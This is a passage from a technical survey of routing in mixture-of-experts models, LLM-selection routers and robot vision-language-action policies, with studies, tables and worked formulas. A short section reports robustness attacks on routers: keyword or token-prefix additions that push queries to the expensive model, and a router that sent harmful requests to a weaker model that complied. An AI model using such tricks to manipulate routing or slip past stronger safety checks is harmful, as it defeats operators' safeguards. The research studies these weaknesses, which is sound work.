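| Subject only (one set in each format) | 35% | 35% |

Changing the subject reduced the overlap more than changing the format did, but both had large effects. The comparison does not fully separate the two effects, because the texts in each format came from different datasets. The multiple-choice maths set, for example, included science questions. Language also varied, since some of the texts were in Chinese.

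These scores depend on both routing and how neurons respond, but Zhou and colleagues also examined routing directly. They identified the experts that held a disproportionate share of each group's distinctive neurons. On new texts, these experts received a larger share of their own group's tokens than of other groups' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) took solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by many different language models, and compared which experts handled most of the tokens in each solution. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by the same model. Solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more. Different models write in different styles,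 but they may also use different methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

The request seems to affect routes more than whether the model refuses or complies. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared replies that refused a request with replies that complied with it. In three models, an average of 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight most heavily weighted experts were the same for both replies. For refusals of different requests, only 5.3 to 6.7 were the same.

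Zhang and colleagues also added a prefix that encouraged refusal to coding and translation requests. The prefix barely changed the routing of the requests' own tokens, with Jensen-Shannon divergences of 0.01 and 0.03, while the divergence between coding and translation requests was 0.41. This comparison shows that the request affected routing more than the response did. It doesn't show which part of the request mattered, because the two kinds of request differed in template and language as well as in meaning.

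Recording routes only while the model processes the prompt may be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave an MoE model three pairs of prompts. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked about the same concept in plain and mathematical language, and the third asked for solutions in different languages. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in each pair. While it wrote its answers, the routes stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. A crossed test should therefore also record routes during generation and report them separately.

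### Token identity and word meaning

Early studies suggested that routers responded mainly to individual tokens. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies from 2022 to 2024 found little sign of routing by meaning. The OpenMoE developers, for example, looked for experts that specialised in topics, languages or tasks, but mostly found experts for simple categories such as special characters and auxiliary verbs. The models in these studies had 8 to 32 experts, which may have been too few for finer specialisation.

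Olson and colleagues tested six newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. In their first experiment, they kept the word fixed and varied its context. "Carry", for example, has different meanings in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They asked the model to define the word as used in the sentence, supplied the opening of the answer, up to and including that word, and recorded the word's route there. The text immediately before the word was therefore always the same.

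Across 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word, the word's routes overlapped more when it had the same meaning in both sentences. The difference was statistically significant in all six models and was generally larger in the middle layers. But it was small, a few hundredths on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The prompts also asked about the word's meaning, which may have made meaning more prominent than in ordinary use.

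In the second experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the context fixed and varied the word. They replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with "splendid" or "notable". Routes overlapped more when the replacement was closer in meaning, again in all six models. This is weaker evidence that routers use context, because words with similar meanings often have similar vectors before the model uses any context.

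Other results confirm that the same token can take different routes. Wang and colleagues compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones. OpenMoE's developers had reported that its routing was largely independent of context, which Wang and colleagues attribute to insufficient training. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) examined the token that marks the end of an answer and found that its routes after ten different problems formed separate groups, with less than 5% mixing between problems.

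Token identity still has some influence. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every group of texts. The overlap between different groups rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so part of the original difference came from vocabulary. But the gap between within-group and across-group overlap was still 74 to 91% of its original size. The context of these shared tokens must account for most of the gap, although that context includes both subject and wording.

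### Language

Ye and colleagues found that language, token identity and position were mainly in the part of the vector that the router can't read. In the middle layers, these features were almost absent from the part the router can read, but they appeared there in the first and last layers. When the researchers grouped tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, one group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings.

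Translating a prompt should change the routes most in the earliest and latest layers. An average over all layers could hide this pattern, and an experimenter who examined only the first layer might wrongly conclude that language controls the routing in every layer.

### Forcing a different route

Changing the prompt shows what affects the routes, but testing whether the routes affect the answer requires changing them while keeping the prompt fixed. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, did this mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts in each layer. They found the expert in each layer that most often scored highest for a given kind of token, then added a constant to those experts' scores while the model was generating text. As a control, they instead raised the score of one randomly chosen expert in each layer.

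One experiment used the colon, which takes different paths in code and in clock times. When the researchers forced a colon in code onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the model's output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. With a random path, the share was 1.8%.

Paths for topics had much less effect on the text. The researchers built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words was seven times as high as with the random path, but was still only 0.8%. A path for money also raised the probability of money-related words without making them more common in the text. Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly.

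The difference may come from how the text develops after the first change. Once the model has written a digit, further digits become more likely. Steering only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60%. Religious words may not reinforce themselves in this way, so a small increase in their probability has little effect on the text.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found a larger effect on probabilities in a router with a different design. Steering towards an expert associated with time raised the probability of time-related words from 17% to 49%, but steering towards one associated with discourse had little effect. Both studies suggest that the effect of a route depends on the kind of word or format the experimenter chooses.

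These interventions are stronger than ordinary routing. Athmaram and colleagues estimate that theirs gave the promoted expert a weight of about 0.96, while the highest-ranked expert normally gets about 0.42. The religion experts still had an effect at 0.42, but not at 0.125, which is an equal share among eight experts. Removing a single expert that the model had chosen for religious or clock-time text did not reliably do more harm than removing a comparable one. The experiments therefore show that routes can change the answer, but not how much of the model's normal behaviour depends on those routes.

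### Specialised experts or the geometry of hidden states

Researchers disagree about whether to describe these patterns as expert specialisation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) assigned descriptions to individual experts in OLMoE. One expert in layer 7 handles legal citations and journal abbreviations, another handles colons and line breaks in lists, and a third handles geopolitical names. Some of these descriptions are about subject matter and others are about format, so experts can specialise without dividing the work by subject.

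Wang and colleagues argue that the apparent specialisation comes from the geometry of the hidden states, which are the token vectors that the router receives. The router multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, so for two vectors $x$ and $x'$

$$\|Wx - Wx'\| \le \|W\|\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two tokens have nearly identical vectors, their scores must also be nearly identical. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version that considers the directions in which real tokens vary most, and found the expected pattern in five models.

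Two tokens can have very different vectors but identical router scores if the vectors differ only in ways that don't affect the scores. So the model may represent two texts differently even if it routes them the same way.

Wang and colleagues proved in a simplified model that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever all the tokens have in common, since a shared component would push every token towards the same experts. They found that the router suppressed this shared component in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, but did not see this in models trained without the penalty.

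Training does not directly reward the router for dividing experts by subject. As *When Are Experts Misrouted?* points out, the language-modelling loss evaluates only the route the model took, and load balancing depends only on each expert's total load. A division by subject will emerge only if it helps prediction or if the vectors already differ by subject.

The geometric argument explains how similar texts come to share experts, but not what makes their vectors similar. Two medical questions could have similar vectors because both concern medicine or because both are multiple-choice questions. A crossed test is therefore needed whether one describes the result as specialisation or as geometry.

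Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a removal test. While gpt-oss-20b processed the prompt, the routers in its later layers sent an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon to nearly the same experts. Removing the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, made the routes for different subjects less alike. The researchers suggest that these layers were preparing the opening of an answer, which is the same for almost any prompt. Because all inputs share the template, it can't identify a task, but it can hide differences in routing between subjects.

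### When routing by template is correct

A crossed test may find that the routes depend entirely on the template. This can be the right solution, as it is in Nandakumar and colleagues' model. Each task in their simplified language has a set of templates and a table of facts. One task might use "… is in …" with pairs such as Paris and France, while another uses "… is spoken widely in …" with pairs such as Hindi and India.

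One attention head produces a vector for the template and the position in the sentence, and another produces a vector for the subject, such as "Paris". The router gives the subject vector a weight of zero, but the chosen expert uses it to look up the answer. The researchers proved that such a model can bring the total probability of valid next words as close to 1 as desired.

Replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in this model never changes the route, but switching to the other task's template does. A test that crosses subjects with templates would therefore attribute all of the variance in routing to the template. The routing is still correct, because the subject affects the answer but not which expert is needed.

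The construction works only if each template belongs to a single task. Suppose a second task about anatomy also used "… is in …", with pairs such as "retina" and "eye". The router would then need the subject to choose between the geography and anatomy experts, and a router that used only the template would send both tasks to the same expert.

The theorem shows that a template router can work, but not that training will produce one. When Nandakumar and colleagues trained small models without a loss that assigned tasks to experts, the routing was diffuse. Their dataset had five templates for each relation, so one could test the router by rewording a sentence with a different template for the same relation. If the router routes by the relation, the route should stay the same. If the route changes and the answer gets worse, the router is relying on wording that it should ignore.

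### A reference router for comparison

Nobody knows the best route for each token in ordinary text, so Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, created a setting where they could specify a good router in advance. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had 32 experts and used four for each token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

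Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, appear in all the languages. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each token's language and used its confidence to separate language-specific tokens from general ones. Their reference router sent each language-specific token to its language's experts and let the model learn where to send the rest.

The reference router had a lower prediction error than any fully learned router tested, but only when it fixed the routes of about half the tokens. Routing every token by its language gave the worst result. Language identity was therefore useful for routing some tokens, but not all. Strict separation may do worse because each language's experts have to learn the same general tokens separately.

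Falke and colleagues used a score they call routing purity to measure how closely learned routers followed the languages. The score is the largest share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from a single language, averaged over all the experts. It is 1 if each expert receives tokens from only one language and 0.125 if every expert receives all eight languages equally.

The number of texts over which training balanced the load had a large effect on purity. Balancing within each text pushes the router to spread a single language over all the experts. When the load is balanced over many texts at once, each language can have its own experts while the total load stays even. The balancing method had a much smaller effect. In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on a standard mix of data, balancing over more texts also reduced the prediction error, although the load was equally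 even. A router that fails to distinguish kinds of text may therefore have been balanced over too few texts at a time, even if its inputs contain the necessary information.

High purity doesn't show what the router is responding to. Most of the eight languages have their own script, so a single character often reveals the language, and Wikipedia's coverage of subjects also varies by language. Running translations of the same articles through the model would show how much the routes change with language when the subject stays the same.

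## Routers that choose between language models

Some routers choose between whole language models instead of experts inside one model. In the simplest case, the router reads a user's query and sends it to a cheap model or a strong, expensive one before either has answered. The aim is to pay for the strong model only when the cheap one would fail.

Content routing here means choosing a model based on what a query demands, above all its difficulty. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) gives the example of two queries about Python, one asking for the syntax of a common expression and the other for the cause of a bug that appears only when several parts of a program run at once. A router that recognises only the topic would treat them alike.

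Researchers usually train and test these routers on a mixture of benchmarks, some much harder than others. A query's subject and format often reveal its benchmark, so a router can use the benchmark as an identity signal. There is no separate label to delete, so an experimenter has to check whether the router's choice of model still depends on difficulty among queries from the same benchmark.

### Measuring reliance on source and difficulty

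Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, ran this check in August 2026 on six commercial routers, covering 14 settings because some routers have several price or quality options. They used 800 queries, 100 from each of eight categories such as coding, maths and office work. The queries came from 17 benchmarks according to the paper, although its list of sources has 18. The researchers also ran 26 language models on the queries and defined a query's difficulty as the share of models that failed it. They work at Fastino Labs and also tested their own router.

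Their first measure is the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between a query's source and the chosen model. It takes the mutual information $I$, subtracts the amount expected by chance, and rescales the result:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}(I)}{H - \mathbb{E}(I)}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the chosen models, and $\mathbb{E}(I)$ is the average mutual information after shuffling the choices among the queries. The AMI is 1 if the source fully determines the model and about 0 if the choice of model doesn't depend on the source. Suppose a router sends 90 of 100 maths queries and 10 of 100 trivia queries to the strong model. Then $H$ is 1 bit, $I$ is 0.531 bits and $\mathbb{E}(I)$ is about 0.004 bits, so the AMI is 0.53.

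The second measure is a correlation between difficulty and the chosen model's ability, for which the researchers used a published index of model intelligence. They considered every pair of queries that differ in both difficulty and chosen model's ability. A pair is concordant if the harder query went to the abler model, and discordant otherwise. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma is

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

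Suppose four queries have failure rates of 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% across models, and the router sends the second and fourth to the strong model. Three of the four usable pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so γ is 0.5.

When γ is computed over all queries, it can be positive just because the router sends hard benchmarks to strong models. The researchers therefore also computed γ within each source and averaged the results. If a router sends a whole source to one model, γ is undefined for that source because there are no usable pairs.

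### Results for six commercial routers

The table gives ranges over each router's settings. The last column compares each router's accuracy with that of choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that give the same total cost. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) used a similar baseline, and none of the trained routers beat it.

| Router | Source AMI | γ, all queries | γ within sources | Accuracy against random, in points |
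|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (6 settings) | 0.49 to 0.60 | −0.16 to 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.01 | −8.8 to −2.0 |
| Azure (2) | 0.36 to 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.10 | −8.4 to −2.2 |
| Not Diamond (2) | 0.60 to 0.68 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.03 to −0.01 | −8.8 to −4.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router (1) | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −1.0 |
| Nadir (2) | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.17 to 0.21 | −1.8 to −1.4 |
| Orca (1) | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −10.5 |
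| Researchers' own (3 budgets) | 0.36 to 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.53 | −0.7 to −0.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of difficulty (3 budgets) | 0.19 to 0.31 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

No commercial router's overall correlation with difficulty exceeded 0.20. Within sources, the correlations were mostly close to zero, with 95% margins of error between 0.07 and 0.21. Nadir had the highest within-source correlations.

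vLLM's AMI of 0.79 follows from its design. It assigns each query to a category and uses whichever model was most accurate on that category in training. The researchers supplied their own eight categories and training data, so the figure describes this configuration.

Orca's AMI is close to zero because it sent queries from each source to dozens of models, using 96 different models for the 800 queries. Its choices were also almost unrelated to difficulty, and its accuracy was the furthest below the random baseline. A router that picked models at random would also have an AMI near zero, so a low AMI is not evidence that a router uses content. Orca adjusts its choices as queries arrive, and the researchers sent it 1,000 queries beforehand, but with 187 models to choose from, it may still have been trying out models.

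A router can also have a moderately high AMI without routing by source. The router given each query's true difficulty has an AMI of up to 0.31, because some sources contain more hard queries than others. The within-source correlation is therefore more informative than the AMI.

But γ measures only whether the share of queries sent to the strong model tends to rise or fall with difficulty. Suppose a router sends exactly the middle fifth of queries by difficulty to the strong model. Its choices depend entirely on difficulty, but γ is 0 because half of its usable pairs are concordant and half are discordant. If it instead sent the fifth between the 60th and 80th percentiles, γ would be 0.5. An experimenter should therefore also report the share of queries sent to the strong model at each level of difficulty.

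The accuracy column doesn't isolate the effect of source routing, because the routers also chose from different models. Nadir, for example, offered only Claude models. For routers without access to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the researchers repeated the comparison with a random choice between two slightly older models. Five of the 14 settings were then within the margin of error of random choice, and the other nine did worse. The researchers conclude that a poor selection of models is the more likely cause when a router loses to random choice.

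### Why the usual objective rewards source routing

Benchmarks usually judge a router by how much accuracy it achieves for a given total cost. Many routers pursue this goal by choosing the model with the largest value of

$$\hat{q} - \lambda \hat{c}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the predicted probability of a right answer, $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost and λ sets the importance of cost. Providers charge by the length of the answer, which varies greatly between benchmarks. The objective therefore favours using the strong model where its answers are short.

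Suppose a test contains 100 trivia questions with short answers and 100 coding tasks with long ones. Half of the items in each group are harder than the rest.

| 50 queries of each kind | Cheap model right | Strong model right | Extra cost of strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, easier | 90% | 100% | 1 cent |
| Trivia, harder | 40% | 70% | 1 cent |
| Coding, easier | 80% | 95% | 10 cents |
| Coding, harder | 10% | 40% | 10 cents |

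With $1 to spend, a router that sends all the trivia to the strong model gains 5 + 15 = 20 right answers. No other way of spending the dollar gains as many, so the best router at this budget needs only the source of each query. A router that starts with the hardest queries can afford to send ten of the harder coding tasks to the strong model, which gains three right answers, fewer than the 3.9 gained by choosing at random.

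The result changes if every answer from the strong model costs the same amount, the average of 5.5 cents. Sending it 100 queries then costs $5.50, whichever queries the router selects. Selecting by source adds at most 22.5 correct answers, selecting at random adds 21.3, and selecting the harder half of each source adds 30.

Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal. With actual costs, a fixed assignment of sources to models beat random choice at the two lowest budgets, but it tied with random choice or did worse when they charged each model's average cost for every answer. In a separate comparison, they sent a fifth of the queries to a strong model and the rest to a cheap one. Sending the fifth with the shortest answers to the strong model gave 59.5% accuracy, 1.6 points below sending the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price.

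The hardest queries also offer little gain in accuracy, because the strong model often fails them too. If a model of ability θ answers a query of difficulty $d$ with probability $\sigma(\theta - d)$, the gain from replacing a model of ability 0 with one of ability 2 is

$$\sigma(2-d) - \sigma(-d)$$

This is 46 points at $d = 1$ but only 4 points at $d = 5$. In the researchers' data, using the strong model for queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave 6.3 points more accuracy than using it for the hardest fifth.

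They propose charging average costs, judging difficulty predictions within each source, and rewarding routers for sending hard queries to the strong model even when that model fails. They call the last proposal a design choice that readers may reject. Their own router does well by these standards, so the strength of its results depends partly on accepting them. Charging average costs is also debatable, because a customer pays for the actual length of each answer. The trivia-first router in the example is the right one for someone who cares only about accuracy per dollar.

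### Adding keywords to a query

The figures for commercial routers are correlations, but Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, changed the queries. They added words associated with maths or coding to writing, science and role-play queries that a router had sent to the weaker model. On average, 98% of the choices switched to the strong model.

This resembles a swap test because it combines one category's cue with another category's content. It shows that adding the words was enough to change the route. The researchers report no control with unrelated words, and they tested only queries that the router originally sent to the weak model. Adding a coding term may also change what a query asks for. A fuller test would add neutral words to some queries and remove technical terms from hard coding queries while keeping the task the same.

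*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, describes an attack that avoids some of these problems. Adding a short string of tokens to the start of any query can send it to the expensive model without changing the query's apparent content or worsening the answer.

Kassem and colleagues also tested simple queries, defined as those the weak model answers as well as the strong one. Three open-source routers, trained on judgments by people and a language model of which answer was better, sent 92 to 100% of simple coding problems and 98 to 100% of simple maths problems to the strong model. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent it only 30% and 32% of the coding problems, but 64% and 70% of the maths problems.

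These shares depend on the threshold for using the strong model. Raising one router's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the strong model's share of maths queries on another benchmark from 100% to 0%. A high share at one threshold could therefore mean that the router sends many queries of every kind to the strong model. But at the default setting, the same router sent only 20% of writing queries to the strong model, so it did treat the categories differently.

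Category routing can also affect safety. That router sent 96% of a set of harmful requests to the weaker model, which complied with every attack the researchers tried. The stronger model refused the plainly worded requests.

### Similar findings on larger benchmarks

Two benchmark studies that Wang and colleagues cite also found that routers rely on coarse patterns. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routers on data from 21 datasets and 33 models. The comparison included two reference routers. One is given each query's dataset and always uses the model that scored best on that dataset. The other picks a model that answers the query correctly whenever one exists. The table shows average accuracy.

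| | 20 small models | 13 large models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router tested | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| A correct model for each query, if any | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers were nearly as accurate as the one that uses only the dataset each query comes from. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from routing may come from broad distinctions, such as between maths and code. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the routers made the same choices, but two other results support this explanation. The best router in both settings groups queries by meaning and picks one model for each group, without training a neural network. And replacing the model that represents the queries' meaning with much weaker ones made little difference.

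Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the routers favoured whichever model was strongest overall and barely changed their choices on hard queries, which few models answered correctly. The routers failed to respond to content, but a router can prefer the same model for every query without using the query's source.

Expanding the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 queries, using a larger network to read them and training that network for routing raised the accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. The routers were still 13 points below one that always finds a correct model. Lu and colleagues suggest that a query alone may not contain enough information to predict which model will succeed, and that a router may need to see part of an attempted answer.

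### Is routing by source good enough?

A source router could be adequate if queries in use resemble the benchmarks. In *LLMRouterBench*, the best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% over the best single large model, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. Source is also relevant when models specialise. Wang and colleagues found that choosing by source beat choosing by difficulty on an older collection of models called SPROUT, but specialisation was weak among their own 26 models.

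The training problems in each category must also be about as hard as users' problems. If the maths problems in training are mostly hard, a source router learns to use the strong model for all maths. If 80% of those problems need the strong model but only 20% of users' maths problems do, four out of five calls to the strong model for maths are unnecessary. The open-source routers that sent simple sums to the strong model made this kind of mistake.

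Trained routers can do worse on new tasks than a system that always uses the largest model. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested routers on three benchmarks absent from their training. Two earlier routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5%, while always using the largest model gave 64.5%. The paper's own router reached 66.1%, so a trained router can work on new tasks.

When the training data for the difficulty predictor in Wang and colleagues' router included the test categories, its predictions had a γ of 0.59 with true difficulty over all queries and 0.39 within sources. On categories absent from training, these fell to 0.12 and 0.28. The predictor mostly got worse at estimating how hard each source is on average, while its ranking of queries within a source declined less. A router that relies on source averages should therefore degrade more when its traffic changes than one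 that judges individual queries.

None of these studies establishes how closely the benchmarks resemble real traffic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark tasks may not reflect it. Their queries were all in English, and each was a single request, whereas users often hold longer conversations. An operator could test the router on real traffic by running both models on a sample of users' queries and comparing the router's choices with the results within each category.

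### Is there much left to route?

The routing rule may hardly matter when the pair of models is well chosen. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 on the 800 queries and cost 96% less. When choosing between these two, neither the researchers' own router nor one with perfect knowledge of difficulty was more accurate than random choice at the same cost. Sending a query to the wrong model does little harm when both models give nearly the same results, as with similar experts inside one model.

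This conclusion depends on the pair of models. Another test used a much weaker cheap model, gpt-oss-20b. With actual costs, routing with perfect knowledge of difficulty did worse than random choice by 1.9 to 6.4 points, because the hardest queries tended to have the longest answers. With average costs, and counting only queries that most models could answer, routing by difficulty beat random choice at most budgets.

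Judging by individual answers, the choice of model also seems to matter for many queries. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that on 35% of queries, some models in a mixed pool were right and others wrong. In *LLMRouterBench*, picking a model that answered correctly for each query would have added about 20 points to the best router's accuracy with small models.

Part of that gap is luck, since at least one of ten models guessing independently on a four-option question will be right 94% of the time. Lu and colleagues checked for this by sampling ten answers from each model and taking the majority answer. The accuracy of always picking a correct model when one exists fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so chance variation between samples explains little of the gap in their data.

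The two findings are compatible because difficulty measures how many models will fail a query, not which ones. A router could predict a query's difficulty perfectly and still not choose the one model that can answer it. Content routing can therefore outperform perfect difficulty routing, and a test that measures only difficulty could fail to detect a router that has learned which model suits which query.

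## Robot policies and other models without a router

A removal test can be used on a model without a router if two cues agree in training and an experimenter can separate them afterwards. Robot policies, models that turn camera images and other inputs into movements, are often trained with two such cues. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn what to do from either the scene or the words.

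Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which start from a model trained on images and text and then learn from demonstrations of robot tasks. The instruction should determine the task, and the image should show where things are. The suspected shortcut is inferring the task from a familiar scene. A policy that still performs the right task with no instruction must be doing this, so good performance after removal is evidence of the shortcut, whereas for a router's task label it would be evidence against one.

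### Why ignoring the instruction costs little

Write $\ell$ for the instruction, $v$ for the image and $a$ for the action. The conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once we know the image. It has an upper bound:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v,a) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The inequality holds because the entropy $H(\ell \mid v,a)$ can't be negative. If the image reveals the instruction, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is close to zero, so the instruction can add almost no information about the action.

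Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, used this bound to calculate what a policy loses by ignoring the instruction. The same mutual information also equals $H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell)$. These two entropies are the lowest average log losses that a policy can reach without and with the instruction, so

$$L_{\text{both}} \le L_{\text{image only}} \le L_{\text{both}} + H(\ell \mid v)$$

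Suppose 95% of training images determine the instruction and the other 5% leave two instructions equally likely. Then $H(\ell \mid v)$ is 0.05 bits, so even perfect use of the instruction can reduce the loss by at most 0.05 bits.

The average uncertainty about the task can be small even when the instruction is essential. If ten equally common tasks start from the same scene, the first image leaves $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, of uncertainty. But once the arm is moving towards the stove, the image shows which task is under way. If only the first 10 of 200 frames are ambiguous, the average over all frames is 0.17 bits. Using the instruction then improves the training objective very little, even though those ten frames determine which task the robot performs.

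The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with little loss of fit to the data, but not that it will, because a policy that reads the instruction fits the same data at least as well. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that in much of the widely used LIBERO benchmark, the instruction and the scene each identify the task. Xu and colleagues expect policies to rely on the image because each demonstration supplies many different images but only one instruction, and because a policy that uses only images is simpler. Experimental results vary by policy.

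### Retraining without one of the inputs

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model with the instruction hidden. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO's four groups of simulated tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
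| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal tasks all use the same scene, so a policy without instructions has to guess the task. The 9.8% result is close to the 10% expected from guessing. In the other groups, the scene usually reveals the task.

The experiment shows that instructions were almost unnecessary for three groups, but it does not show that the model trained with instructions ignored them. The scene cues may fail in other settings. When Lian and colleagues trained on real robot demonstrations and tested in visually different simulated scenes, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard model averaged 55.2% success.

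Language researchers used this kind of test years earlier. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Studies from 2018 showed that models could exploit flaws in the standard datasets and answer from the hypothesis alone, as Singh (2026) recounts in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*.

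Singh studied a shortcut based on how many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. When high overlap went with "implied" and low overlap with "not implied" in 99% of training examples, a small language model scored 95.8% on test examples with the same pattern but 81.1% on balanced ones. A model given only the hypothesis can't measure this overlap, so its failure would not rule out the shortcut.

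The chest X-ray network that Zech and colleagues tested in 2018 could have used the hospital as a shortcut. A network could also recognise a patient and repeat the earlier diagnosis if that patient's scans appear in both the training and test sets. Putting all of a patient's scans in the same set prevents this.

### Replacing the instruction in a trained policy

Xie and Alanwar ran their swap test on two trained VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They also scrambled the letters in some instructions and deleted the text of others. The table shows how often each policy completed the task named in the original or swapped instruction. The Spatial tasks have no valid swaps because they all share one goal.

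| LIBERO tasks | Unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT | Unreadable, π0.5 | Swapped, OpenVLA-OFT | Swapped, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10–13% | 7–12% | 97% | 97% |
| Spatial | 61–64% | 76–79% | – | – |
| Object | 97–100% | 62–72% | 0% | 28% |

On the Goal tasks, where only the instruction identifies the task, both policies almost always followed the new instruction. When they couldn't read it, they defaulted to a behaviour such as turning on the stove. This resembles a collapsed router, which sends every task to the same experts.

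On the Object tasks, the arrangement of objects reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT ignored the new instruction. A single copy trained on all of LIBERO followed the new instruction 98% of the time on the Goal tasks and 0% on the Object tasks, so the difference was not caused by using separately trained copies for the two groups. The same policy can therefore rely on different cues in different scenes, and an average over scenes would hide this.

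Removing an instruction can also cause a false alarm, as zero vectors do in routers. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the nouns in the Object instructions with random ones, which removed the name of the target. π0.5's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, it fell to 64.9%. The Object tasks differ only in which object the robot should move, so the other words did not help identify the task. The larger drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar sentence.

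Wulff (2026) similarly found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that π0.5 and another policy, GR00T N1.7, reacted little to rephrased instructions or the names of absent objects. They reacted strongly to empty instructions and changes in directional words. An empty instruction therefore has the same weakness as a zero vector.

The instruction may affect which object the robot picks up but not whether it picks one up. In *InstructMove*'s tests (2026), π0.5 could find a newly named object in an unchanged scene. But it often grasped something even when the instruction was empty, named an absent object or used only the word "object".

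In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "transport the object horizontally to the left", then measured how often it moved in the instructed direction. Each result is based on 100 trials, and chance is 50%.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction |
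|---|---|
| The usual image for the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Same scene, from another instruction | 66% |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

The instruction alone specifies the direction, but the policy did only slightly better than chance without the image. Part of that drop may be because inputs without an image were unfamiliar to the policy. The last result is stronger evidence of a shortcut because the policy moved against the instruction more often than with it.

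### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

In LIBERO's Object demonstrations, the target object is always in the same place for a given instruction. A policy could therefore respond to the instruction but still take a shortcut, memorizing where each named object is instead of looking for it, much as a router can memorize which expert goes with each task label.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished this instruction shortcut from the scene shortcut in six VLA policies. They first moved the requested object without changing the instruction. Five policies closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 trials. But this test can't separate the two shortcuts, because the old position is both where the scene's usual task happens and where the named object stood in training.

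They then kept a familiar scene but requested a different object in it. They chose cases in which that object's position in training differed from both its current position and the position of the scene's usual task. The table shows where each policy first closed the gripper.

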